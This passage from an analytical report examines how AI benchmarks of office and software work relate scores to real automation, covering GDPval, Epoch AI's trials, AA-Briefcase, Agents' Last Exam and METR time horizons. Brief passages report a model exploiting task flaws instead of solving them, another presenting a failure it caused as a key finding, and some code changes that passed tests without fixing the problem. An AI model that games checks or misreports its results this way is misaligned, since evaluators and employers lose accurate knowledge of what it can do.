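The last column is each share multiplied by GPT-5's 61% loss rate. About one output in 55 was catastrophic, which is rare for a benchmark but alarming for a medical or legal office that handles many cases a week.

Patwardhan and colleagues rated the severity of losses only for GPT-5, and OpenAI published no comparable ratings with GPT-5.2's scores, so we can't tell whether the catastrophic share has changed. If 3% of GPT-5.5's losses were still catastrophic, the rate would have fallen to about one output in 220 because the model loses less often. But the mix of losses could easily have changed too. A newer model might stop producing broken files, which are obvious and mostly harmless, but still occasionally make a confident error that does real damage.

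### What a win-or-tie rate does and doesn't measure

The grader decides whether the model's work or the expert's is better. Work can be worse than an expert's and still be good enough, so a win-or-tie rate of 50% doesn't mean that a model has automated half the tasks.

When experts rated GPT-5's losses a second time, they judged about 71% of them acceptable or better than the human's work. GPT-5 had won or tied on 39% of all outputs, and adding these losses raises the share that an expert might call usable to about 82%. That is a high estimate, because nobody rated the wins again and some of them would probably have become losses.

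The comparison can also overstate automation, because an output may compare well with an expert's and still need a human edit. One judge said a GPT-5.2 output looked like the work of a professional company but still had minor errors to correct. The standard matters a great deal. GPT-5.5 passed only 6.25% of the freelance projects, though the tasks differ as well.

An average win rate also doesn't show how the wins are distributed across tasks. A model with a 50% win rate might beat the expert every time on half the tasks, in which case an employer could hand those tasks over. Or it might win half the time on every task, and the employer would have to check all of its work. Patwardhan and colleagues found that win rates were highest on tasks of under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

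A human expert would not score 100% either. Two equally good experts would win equally often, so each one's win-or-tie rate would be 50% plus half the share of ties. With GPT-5.2's share of ties, that rate would be about 61%. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9%, about ten points higher.

Disagreement between graders also holds the rate down. Suppose a model's work is better on every task and each grader recognises this with probability q. Ignoring ties, two graders agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so agreement of 71% implies that q is about 82%. The model would then win only about 82% of comparisons. Graders agree more when the difference in quality is obvious, so this isn't a fixed ceiling, but a score in the eighties may leave little room to measure further progress.

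### What checking does to the saving

OpenAI reported that models could complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than experts, a figure that leaves out human oversight. Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated the saving when a professional reviews the model's work and does the task from scratch if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's time, R the review time, H the time the professional needs to do the task alone, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. They define w as the rate at which graders call the model's work better, but their 39.0% for GPT-5 matches its win-or-tie rate.

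On average H was 404 minutes and R was 109 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professional, so M was about 4.5 minutes. The expected time is therefore

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

The 90-fold speed advantage falls to 1.12-fold, which saves 44 minutes on a task of nearly seven hours. The same calculation for cost, with $361 for the professional's work and $86 for the review, gives about $307, a saving of 15%.

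| Model | Win-or-tie rate | Speed-up without review | Speed-up with review and redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× |

Using GPT-4o this way would have wasted time. The method saves time only if wH is greater than M + R, which at GPT-5's speed requires a success rate above 28%. If the review took more than about 153 minutes, using GPT-5 would waste time too. Even with a model that always succeeded, the method would be only 3.6 times faster than the professional, because someone would still spend 109 minutes checking each piece of work.

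GPT-5.2 did better on this calculation despite being slower. OpenAI said it worked more than 11 times as fast as professionals, which means it took at most 37 minutes a task. With the same review time and its 70.9% win-or-tie rate, the expected time is about 263 minutes a task, a speed-up of roughly 1.5 times.

The professional could also ask the model to try again. If every attempt has the same chance w of success, the expected time with unlimited retries is (M + R)/w, or 291 minutes for GPT-5. This is optimistic if some tasks are much harder for the model than others. If its success rate were 58% on half the tasks and 20% on the rest, which still averages 39%, the expected time would rise to about 382 minutes and nearly all of the saving would disappear. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that people would improve their prompts between attempts and get faster at reviewing.

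The calculation assumes that a failed draft is worthless, which is probably too pessimistic. If fixing one took half as long as starting over, GPT-5's expected time would fall to about 237 minutes. The calculation also leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Skipping the review would save about $360 a task, but with one catastrophic output in 55, the saving would disappear if each caused an average loss of more than about $20,000. Lighter checking may make sense for the many tasks where a mistake could never cost that much.

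### GDPval v2 and GDPval-AA

OpenAI has since built a harder, internal version called GDPval v2. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes its assignments as longer and drawn from projects in consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol 5.3 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol.

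Those gains are hard to interpret without the scores. A gain of 6.2 percentage points would remove about a tenth of the failures if the starting score were 40%, but about two fifths if it were 85%. The tasks are also new, so these results cannot be added to the original series.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs GDPval-AA, its own version of the original test. The company gives models the 220 gold tasks, a command line and a web browser. AI judges then compare the models' outputs with each other, and the company converts the results into Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead again corresponds to odds of ten to one.

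In the first version of GDPval-AA, Gemini 3 Pro was the only judge. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reported ratings of 1,428 for GPT-5.2 and 1,399 for Claude Opus 4.5. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, the second version introduced a panel of three AI judges and raised the limit on a model's working steps from 100 to 250. A panel reduces the effect of one judge's quirks but can't correct a weakness all three share.

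On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1,856. The scale now fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. The 438-point difference between GPT-5.2's old rating and Claude Opus 5.5's new one doesn't measure progress, because the judges, the software and the scale all changed in between.

Even on a fixed scale, a model's rating can rise without any change in the share of tasks it completes. On the freelance test, Manus scored about 100 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both failed nearly every project. Two models that both complete every task could also be 100 points apart. Claude Opus 5.5's lead of 266 points over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash implies that judges would prefer its work about 82% of the time, but it doesn't show how much of either model's work an employer could use.

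Artificial Analysis also converts the second version's ratings into numbers that look like percentages. For its overall index of model ability, it subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5. That score means the model's rating is halfway along a range the company chose, not that the model completed half of the tasks.

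## Office projects marked against a checklist

Three tests from 2026 grade AI models' office work against a checklist, which allows two kinds of score. The partial-credit score is the average share of items that the work satisfies, and the all-criteria pass rate is the share of tasks on which it satisfies every item. The pass rate is a much closer measure of full automation, and it is usually far lower than the partial-credit score. In October 2026 the two leading models satisfied 65% of the checklist items for a set of tasks from Epoch AI's own work, but Epoch AI would not have accepted any of the results as delivered.

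### From items to whole tasks

Suppose a task has n checklist items and a model satisfies each one independently with probability q. The model completes the whole task with probability qⁿ.

| Items satisfied | Full completion, 5 items | 10 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 12% | 1% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

On a ten-item checklist, raising the pass rate per item from 65% to 70% adds only 1.5 percentage points to the share of projects completed in full, while raising it from 90% to 95% adds 25. Several generations of models could therefore improve steadily on the items while the automated share hardly changed, and the next one or two generations could then raise it very quickly.

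Real checklist items are rarely independent. A model that overlooks the one spreadsheet a whole report depends on may fail every item at once. Tasks also differ in difficulty. If a model satisfies 95% of items on half of the tasks and 35% on the other half, its partial-credit score is still 65%, but it completes about 30% of the ten-item tasks, instead of the 1% expected if it had a 65% chance on every item. If all of a task's items pass or fail together, the full-completion rate equals the partial-credit score.

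The share of projects fully completed can also be lower than the formula predicts. For example, if a model always meets the same nine of ten checklist items, it scores 90% but doesn't fully complete any projects.

If each task has ten checklist items, an average score of 65% is compatible with any full-completion rate from zero to 65%. An average of 95% narrows the range to 50–95%, and an average of 99% narrows it to 90–99%. So partial credit reliably indicates the rate of full automation only when scores are very high.

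### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI began with a small trial in February 2026. Anson Ho, a researcher there, gave AI agents three tasks from the group's work, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, and judged whether he would use the results. He chose tasks he expected to be fairly hard for AI, and the agents failed all three.

One task was the newsletter article that Ho preferred to rewrite from scratch. Another was to rebuild the web interface for GATE, Epoch AI's economic simulation, which has over forty parameters. Claude Code produced a working site, but many of its predictions were far from the official ones, and users couldn't compare different settings. The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and to Substack, a newsletter platform. This takes Ho about two hours, most of it tedious. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text to Substack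 but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

Ho also forecast when AI would succeed at each task:

| Task | Chance by end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the GATE interface | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
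| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

If the three outcomes are independent, these forecasts give a 77% chance that AI would still fail all the tasks at the end of 2026. Ho expected the article to take the longest, although he finds writing one much easier than building the interface.

Epoch AI then expanded the trial into the Epoch Automation Reports, in which it grades models by the standards it sets for its employees. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October test. Six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

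Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at about 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that a score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could hand the task over. A score of 65% meant they would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it.

This result fits the simple formula. If each task has ten independent items, a model scoring 65% would be expected to complete about 0.15 of the 11 tasks, so zero is by far the most likely outcome. But 11 tasks are too few to estimate the true rate precisely. With zero successes in 11 tasks, the 95% interval is 0% to about 26%.

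The models don't seem to have missed items at random, though. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models may have scored well on the easier items. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into useful experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing such a small token budget that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented this as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style to work from, but still crammed too much into a chart that a human designer kept simple.

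If most tasks include one or two items that require this kind of judgement, the next model could satisfy many more of the easy items and still complete no tasks. A model with better judgement could then go from completing none to completing many. It is therefore hard to predict from a score of 65% when a model will complete its first tasks.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested those two newer models and four others. None met the employee standard overall, though a model could still have done a task or two acceptably.

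### When testers remove the tasks that models can do

Epoch AI could largely hand over one task, making a basic chart. Hong and colleagues report that Fable 5.1 can make an acceptable one on its first try most of the time. Epoch AI now partly automates this step in its daily work and has removed the task from the test.

Removing the chart task saves grading time, as excluding writing projects does in the freelance test, but it hides the change that this kind of test might be expected to detect. If the chart task had remained as a twelfth task and Fable 5.1 had passed it, the model would have completed 8% of the tasks instead of none. Its partial-credit score would have risen less, from 65% to about 68% if every task counted equally.

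Repeatedly removing tasks that models can do could hide much more progress. Suppose a test starts with 20 tasks, each new model learns to do two more of them, and the testers drop those two before publishing its score. Every published score would be 0%, even though after five generations the models could do half of the original tasks. The partial-credit score could even fall, because the remaining tasks are the hardest.

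Testers can avoid this by keeping retired tasks in the total and counting them as passed. They should also rerun those tasks occasionally, because a newer model may be worse at something its predecessor did well.

### AA-Briefcase: work from scattered files

AA-Briefcase tests whether AI models can find what they need in a company's messy records. It has 91 tasks across four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks, in fields such as data science, product management and corporate strategy. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes nearly 2,000 source files, including more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. Some files contradict each other, and an AI model may have to search hundreds of files to produce one financial model or board presentation.

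AI systems mark the work by checking it against pass-or-fail criteria and comparing its analysis and presentation with those of another model's work. Artificial Analysis combines the results into an Elo rating. All 91 tasks are private.

When the test launched in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed the largest share of the criteria but met all of them on only 3% of tasks, or about three out of 91 (95% interval roughly 1% to 9%). On 31 of the tasks, no model passed more than half of the criteria.

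Artificial Analysis groups models by their average score, and the strongest group, which includes Fable 5, passed about 55% of the criteria that required only the prompt and about 40% of those that required five or more files. If a task had ten independent criteria and a model passed 55% of them on average, it would meet all ten in about one in 400 tasks. Fable 5 met every criterion in about one in 30. It presumably passes more criteria than its group's average, but it would need to pass about 70% for the same calculation to give one in 30. Fable 5 completed a few tasks while 31 were very hard, which suggests that uneven difficulty explains at least part of the difference between the calculated and actual rates.

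The kind of error changes as models improve. Weaker models most often miss relevant files, submit something unusable or submit nothing. Stronger models more often do most of the work but overlook a requirement, which may be in the request or buried in a source file. Models at every level commonly make formatting mistakes and submit wrong or unfinished analysis. They could probably avoid some of the formatting mistakes by looking at their work before submitting it. Fable 5 looked at images of its work 21 times per task on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hardly ever did and often submitted files it had never looked at.

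This change in errors may affect how partial credit relates to full completion. A missing file fails every checklist item at once, while an overlooked requirement may fail only one. As overlooked requirements replace missing files, failures on different items become less correlated, and a model needs a higher partial-credit score to complete the same share of tasks. The errors also become harder for a supervisor to notice. A missing presentation is obvious, but finding out that a presentation ignores a condition in one of 3,500 emails could take nearly as long as doing the task.

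Later models have higher ratings. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, an updated version of the test, gives these figures for Anthropic's models at their highest reasoning setting:

| Model | Released | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 1,653 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 1,669 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 1,796 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September 2026 | 1,811 |
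| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 1,781 |

Fable 5.2 scored 112 points higher than Fable 5.1, far more than the margin of error of about ten points on each rating. But Sonnet 5.5 had scored higher two months earlier, so Fable 5.2 did not raise the top score. Blockchain News (2026) gives Fable 5's rating at launch as 1,587, on an earlier version of the test. As with GDPval-AA, the ratings don't measure how many more tasks the newer models complete.

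### Agents' Last Exam: specialist work checked by scripts

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of work, from video editing to programming machine tools. More than 250 industry experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. The collection has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, and the launch results come from the about 150 tasks that are public. Each agent works on a virtual computer with the relevant professional software and has up to five hours.

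Sun and colleagues rejected tasks that could only be graded by asking a model whether the result looked right. Scripts do most of the grading by comparing the agent's files with an expert's reference. Where a task needs an AI judge, for example to examine a video clip, the judge answers narrow yes-or-no questions. These methods should help keep the standard the same across model generations, which is hard when a judge grades on overall impression.

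Many tasks have a gate, a condition the work must meet to earn any credit. For example, if an agent's instructions would make a cutting tool collide with something, the task scores zero, however accurate the finished surface would have been. Work that passes the gate is scored for quality, and a full pass requires full credit.

Sun and colleagues divide the public tasks into three tiers. Near-Term contains tasks that current agents can partly complete, Full-Spectrum contains at least one task from every field, and Last-Exam contains the hardest tasks. The next table compares GPT-5.5's results in OpenAI's Codex with Epoch AI's result and the formula for ten independent items.

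| Tasks | Partial credit | Full completion, by the formula | Full completion, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's tasks (two leaders) | 65% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Near-Term | 64.7% | 1.3% | 38.1% |
| Full-Spectrum | 36.0% | 0.004% | 22.7% |
| Last-Exam | 11.2% | Almost 0% | 0% |

The models earned almost the same partial credit on Epoch AI's tasks as on the Near-Term tier, but they completed none of Epoch AI's tasks and 38% of the Near-Term ones. If the true completion rate on Epoch AI's tasks had been 38%, there would have been only about a 0.5% chance of zero successes in 11, so the difference is probably real. It doesn't mean that Epoch AI's tasks are harder in general, because gates make scores cluster near zero and some Near-Term tasks are much easier than others. Among the tasks it didn't complete, GPT-5.5 averaged only about 43% on Near-Term tasks and about 17% on Full-Spectrum ones.

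Partial credit and full completion can even rank two systems in opposite orders. On the Near-Term tier, GPT-5.5 earned 67.4% partial credit in ALE-Claw, a simple scaffold that Sun and colleagues built, and 64.7% in Codex. But it fully completed 32.8% of the tasks in ALE-Claw and 38.1% in Codex. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The launch results also allow some comparisons between successive models in the same scaffold:

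| Scaffold | Models | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 7.2% to 24.0% |
| ALE-Claw | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 11.8% to 23.0% |
| OpenClaw | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 20.5% to 21.1% |
| OpenClaw | Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 | 14.1% to 15.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 | 13.2% to 15.8% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 | 15.8% to 22.0% |

The newer model did better in every row, which is good evidence that the rate of full completion usually rises from one release to the next. The size of the rise is much less certain, because it can depend heavily on the scaffold. GPT-5.5 completed over three times as many tasks as GPT-5.4 in Codex, but hardly any more in OpenClaw, an independent scaffold. Sun and colleagues found that the choice of model usually matters about three times as much as the choice of scaffold, but this pair of models is clearly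 an exception.

With about 150 tasks, the smaller gains could also be due to chance. The rise of 6.2 points from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 has a 95% interval of about −3 to 15 points, if the two results are independent.

Nearly every system completed nothing on the hardest tier. Better general reliability may not be enough to change that. Sun and colleagues traced about three quarters of the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 to misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agent often lacked specialist knowledge and wrote an improvised script when an expert would have used the proper software.

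In November 2026, OpenAI published partial-credit results for GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK reports that it scored 5.2 percentage points above GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 points above Claude Fable 5.2. The comparison with Fable 5.2 is inexact, because GPT-6.2 Astra was scored on 122 tasks and Fable 5.2 on only 113. The leaderboard excluded the nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced Fable 5.2. If Fable 5.2 averaged 50% on the 113, including the other nine would change its score by at most 3.7 points, so GPT-6.2 Astra would still lead.

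A gain of 5.2 points gives very little indication of how many more tasks GPT-6.2 Astra fully completes than its predecessor. Across 122 tasks, it is equivalent to about 63 tasks each gaining ten points. The share of tasks fully completed wouldn't change if those 63 rose from 40% to 50%, but it would increase by 52 percentage points if they rose from 90% to 100%. Neither extreme is likely, but the true figure could be almost anywhere between them. The launch results can't provide it either, because they covered a larger set of tasks and older models.

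### Which items should decide whether a task passes

An all-criteria pass rate treats every checklist item as essential. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a 480-task test of professional work, defends this rule by arguing that its criteria are all must-haves, so missing any one leaves the task incomplete. It reports partial credit separately and recommends this measure mainly for training, where a model can learn from small improvements.

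Many checklists include items that are not essential to an employer. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents on 60 tasks, sorts its criteria by severity and lets only the two most serious kinds, "crux" and "critical", block a pass. A model with an independent 65% chance of satisfying each item would complete about 1% of tasks if all ten items had to pass, but about 27% if only three did. A test that requires minor items can therefore understate how much work people could already hand over to models. A developer can also raise its reported pass rate without improving its model by reclassifying items as minor.

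A checklist can also be too lenient, which is why the Center for AI Safety has evaluators judge each freelance project as a whole. Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of legal work, keeps the checklist but adds a separate search for invented facts. Work that satisfies every item still gets no credit if it contains a serious fabrication, such as a citation to a case that doesn't exist.

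## METR's software tasks: from task length to share solved

METR, a nonprofit research group, reports how long a task an AI model can complete, rather than what share of tasks it completes. It measures length by the time a skilled person needs. On software tasks, the length at which leading models succeed half the time grew from about four minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The share of tasks solved rises much more slowly, at a rate that depends on the mix of short and long tasks. METR scores its tasks with computer programs, and code that passes these checks is often not good enough to use.

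### Timing people, then testing models

Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Task length seemed a promising measure because, according to METR's 2025 announcement, agents had more trouble stringing many actions together than performing single steps.

In January 2026 METR moved to a set of 228 tasks called Time Horizon 1.1. Most are software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity tasks, such as implementing a function or training a classifier. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.

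METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks and times them, typically collecting four attempts per task. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR lacked valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

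These professionals have never seen the project before, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knows the project would be faster, by up to ten times according to an estimate that the commentator Ramez Naam mentions in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

METR then runs each model six times on every task in a suitable scaffold, checks for cheating and fits a curve to the results. The log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time rises:

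log-odds of success = α − β log₂T.

T is the human time, α depends on the model's ability, and β is the drop in log-odds each time the task doubles in length. The 50% time horizon, h, is the length at which the log-odds are zero, so log₂h = α/β. Substituting h gives a more convenient form of the same curve:

P = 1/(1 + (T/h)ᵏ), where k = β/0.69.

A larger k means success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works. When models complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

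The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% success rate. It is a quarter of the 50% horizon when k is 1, and can be much shorter when k is lower. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Opus 4.5's horizons on METR's earlier task set as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, which implies a k of about 0.6.

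An employer who wanted to stop checking a model's work would need an even higher success rate. With k equal to 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes or less. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

A model may do some tasks reliably even when their length is near its 50% horizon. METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

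### Current horizons and their uncertainty

The first five rows below come from METR's January 2026 update, and the last comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, between the two publications, so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
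| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

From 2025 on, each model's interval overlaps the next one's, so the increase from any one model to the next is uncertain. The roughly 60-fold rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is far too large to be noise.

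METR estimates that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The doubling time is 131 days (interval 107 to 161) for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. These estimates depend on the choice of tasks. On the previous set of 170 tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days for mostly the same models. The new set lowered the horizon estimates for GPT-4 and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made progress look faster.

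Errors in the human timings affect the growth rate less than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied how the timings were handled and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon doubles but the growth rate stays the same. But if METR used stronger professionals for the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short, and METR would underestimate the growth rate. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

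A more serious problem is that the best models now solve nearly all the tasks. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks the model fails as well as tasks it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, which left little evidence of where its limit was and pushed the top of its interval to 66 hours. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", Lee reports. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. In its February 2026 progress report, METR described the set as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five tasks are that long.

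Cheating can make the figure even less certain. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model exploited flaws in some tasks instead of doing them. Its horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Metavert reports that METR considered none of these figures robust.

In November 2026, METR released a new version of the test that adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs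 judgement than at coding.

### Turning a horizon into a share

A model's horizon h gives its chance of success P at every task length T, so averaging P over a set of tasks gives the share that the model would complete. This example uses k = 1, so that P = 1/(1 + T/h), and a set with equal numbers of tasks lasting 6 minutes, 30 minutes, 2 hours, 8 hours and 40 hours.

| Task length | Success with a 2-hour horizon | Success with a 4-hour horizon |
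|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 95.2% | 97.6% |
| 30 minutes | 80.0% | 88.9% |
| 2 hours | 50.0% | 66.7% |
| 8 hours | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| 40 hours | 4.8% | 9.1% |
| Average | 50.0% | 59.1% |

Doubling the horizon raises the share of tasks solved by nine percentage points. Most of the gain comes from the two-hour and eight-hour tasks, because doubling the odds of success adds little when the success rate is near 0% or 100%.

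The mix of task lengths therefore determines when the share rises fastest. The next table compares the same mix with a set of only eight-hour tasks.

| Horizon | Share of the mixed set | Share of the eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 32% | 6% |
| 1 hour | 41% | 11% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 59% | 33% |
| 8 hours | 68% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 76% | 67% |
| 32 hours | 83% | 80% |
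| 64 hours | 89% | 89% |
| 128 hours | 94% | 94% |

In the mixed set, each doubling of the horizon adds eight or nine percentage points to the share solved until the horizon reaches 16 hours, and then the gains shrink. The share of eight-hour tasks solved rises slowly at first, then by 17 points per doubling as the horizon grows from four to 16 hours, and then slowly again.

If the horizon starts at two hours and doubles every 131 days, the share of the mixed set solved would rise from 50% to 74% in the first year, to 92% in the second and to just under 99% in the third. The yearly gains would shrink from 24 points to 18 and then to about 6, even though the horizon would keep doubling at the same rate.

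If tasks are weighted by hours, doubling the horizon from two hours to four raises the automated share only from 10% to 16%, because the 40-hour tasks make up 79% of the working time in the mixed set. With a gentler curve (k = 0.6, roughly Claude Opus 4.5's value), the same doubling raises the unweighted share to about 58% instead of 59%. These examples assume that task length predicts failure as it does in METR's software tasks, but whether this holds for other kinds of work is disputed.

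Even for software, longer tasks are not always harder. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve instead of the straight line. They found that difficulty rises steadily with task length except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly increases. A small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon tenfold from 3 to 30 minutes, but the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours, takes a much larger improvement. Some of the early doublings on METR's chart probably added little to the share of tasks that models could complete.

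The share is less sensitive than the horizon to measurement error. On the mixed set, the horizon interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to a share between 62% and 90%. The three horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of at least 24, but give shares of 72%, 90% and 97%. These ranges leave out uncertainty about the curve's shape, which matters most for the 40-hour tasks because METR had so few tasks of that length.

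### Passing the tests and being good enough to use

Automatic tests can check whether code works on the cases the test writers thought of. They usually can't check whether it is readable, follows a project's conventions or would be easy to change later. To see how much this matters, METR (2026) asked maintainers of three open-source projects whether they would accept code that had already passed automatic tests.

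The code came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real problems reported in 12 open-source projects. An AI agent changes a project's code to fix a problem, and the benchmark runs tests on the result. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written changes covering 95 problems. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers which changes came from AI. It counted changes that failed the tests as rejected. This seems fair, because maintainers who looked at a small sample of these changes found a valid fix for only one of 27 problems.

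Maintainers don't always agree with past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time scored 50%. After this adjustment, the accepted share was 24 percentage points below the share that passed the tests, with a standard error of 2.7, compared with 35 points before the adjustment. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have gone into the projects.

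The maintainers rejected some changes because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code, and others because the code was poorly written. The balance shifted between generations:

- From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the accepted share rose a lot, but maintainers also found more changes that passed the tests without properly fixing the problem.
- From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the accepted share hardly moved. Many changes that would once have failed the tests now passed them, and the maintainers rejected them for poor code quality.
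- From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality.

Maintainers reviewed 51 test-passing changes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 60 from Opus 4, and 63 from Sonnet 4.5. Judged by the tests alone, there was more progress from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4, but the maintainers saw more from Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5.

Over the whole period, the accepted share rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the passing share. The adjusted and unadjusted results together imply that the passing share rose by about 28 points a year and the adjusted accepted share by about 18. But the standard error of the difference is 5.5 points, so the 95% interval, about −1 to 20, includes zero. When METR included only models that led the benchmark at their release, which excludes GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn alone, the accepted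 share rose faster than the passing share. METR considers the evidence for slower growth in the accepted share weak, and that seems right.

The answer also depends on whether growth is measured in percentage points or in proportion to each share's average. Across the five models, the accepted share averaged about 33% and the passing share about 58%. Relative to those averages, the two grew at about the same rate. The tests clearly overstated how much code was ready to use, but they may not have overstated the rate of improvement by much.

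METR also calculated time horizons by each standard:

| Model | Horizon by automatic tests | Horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
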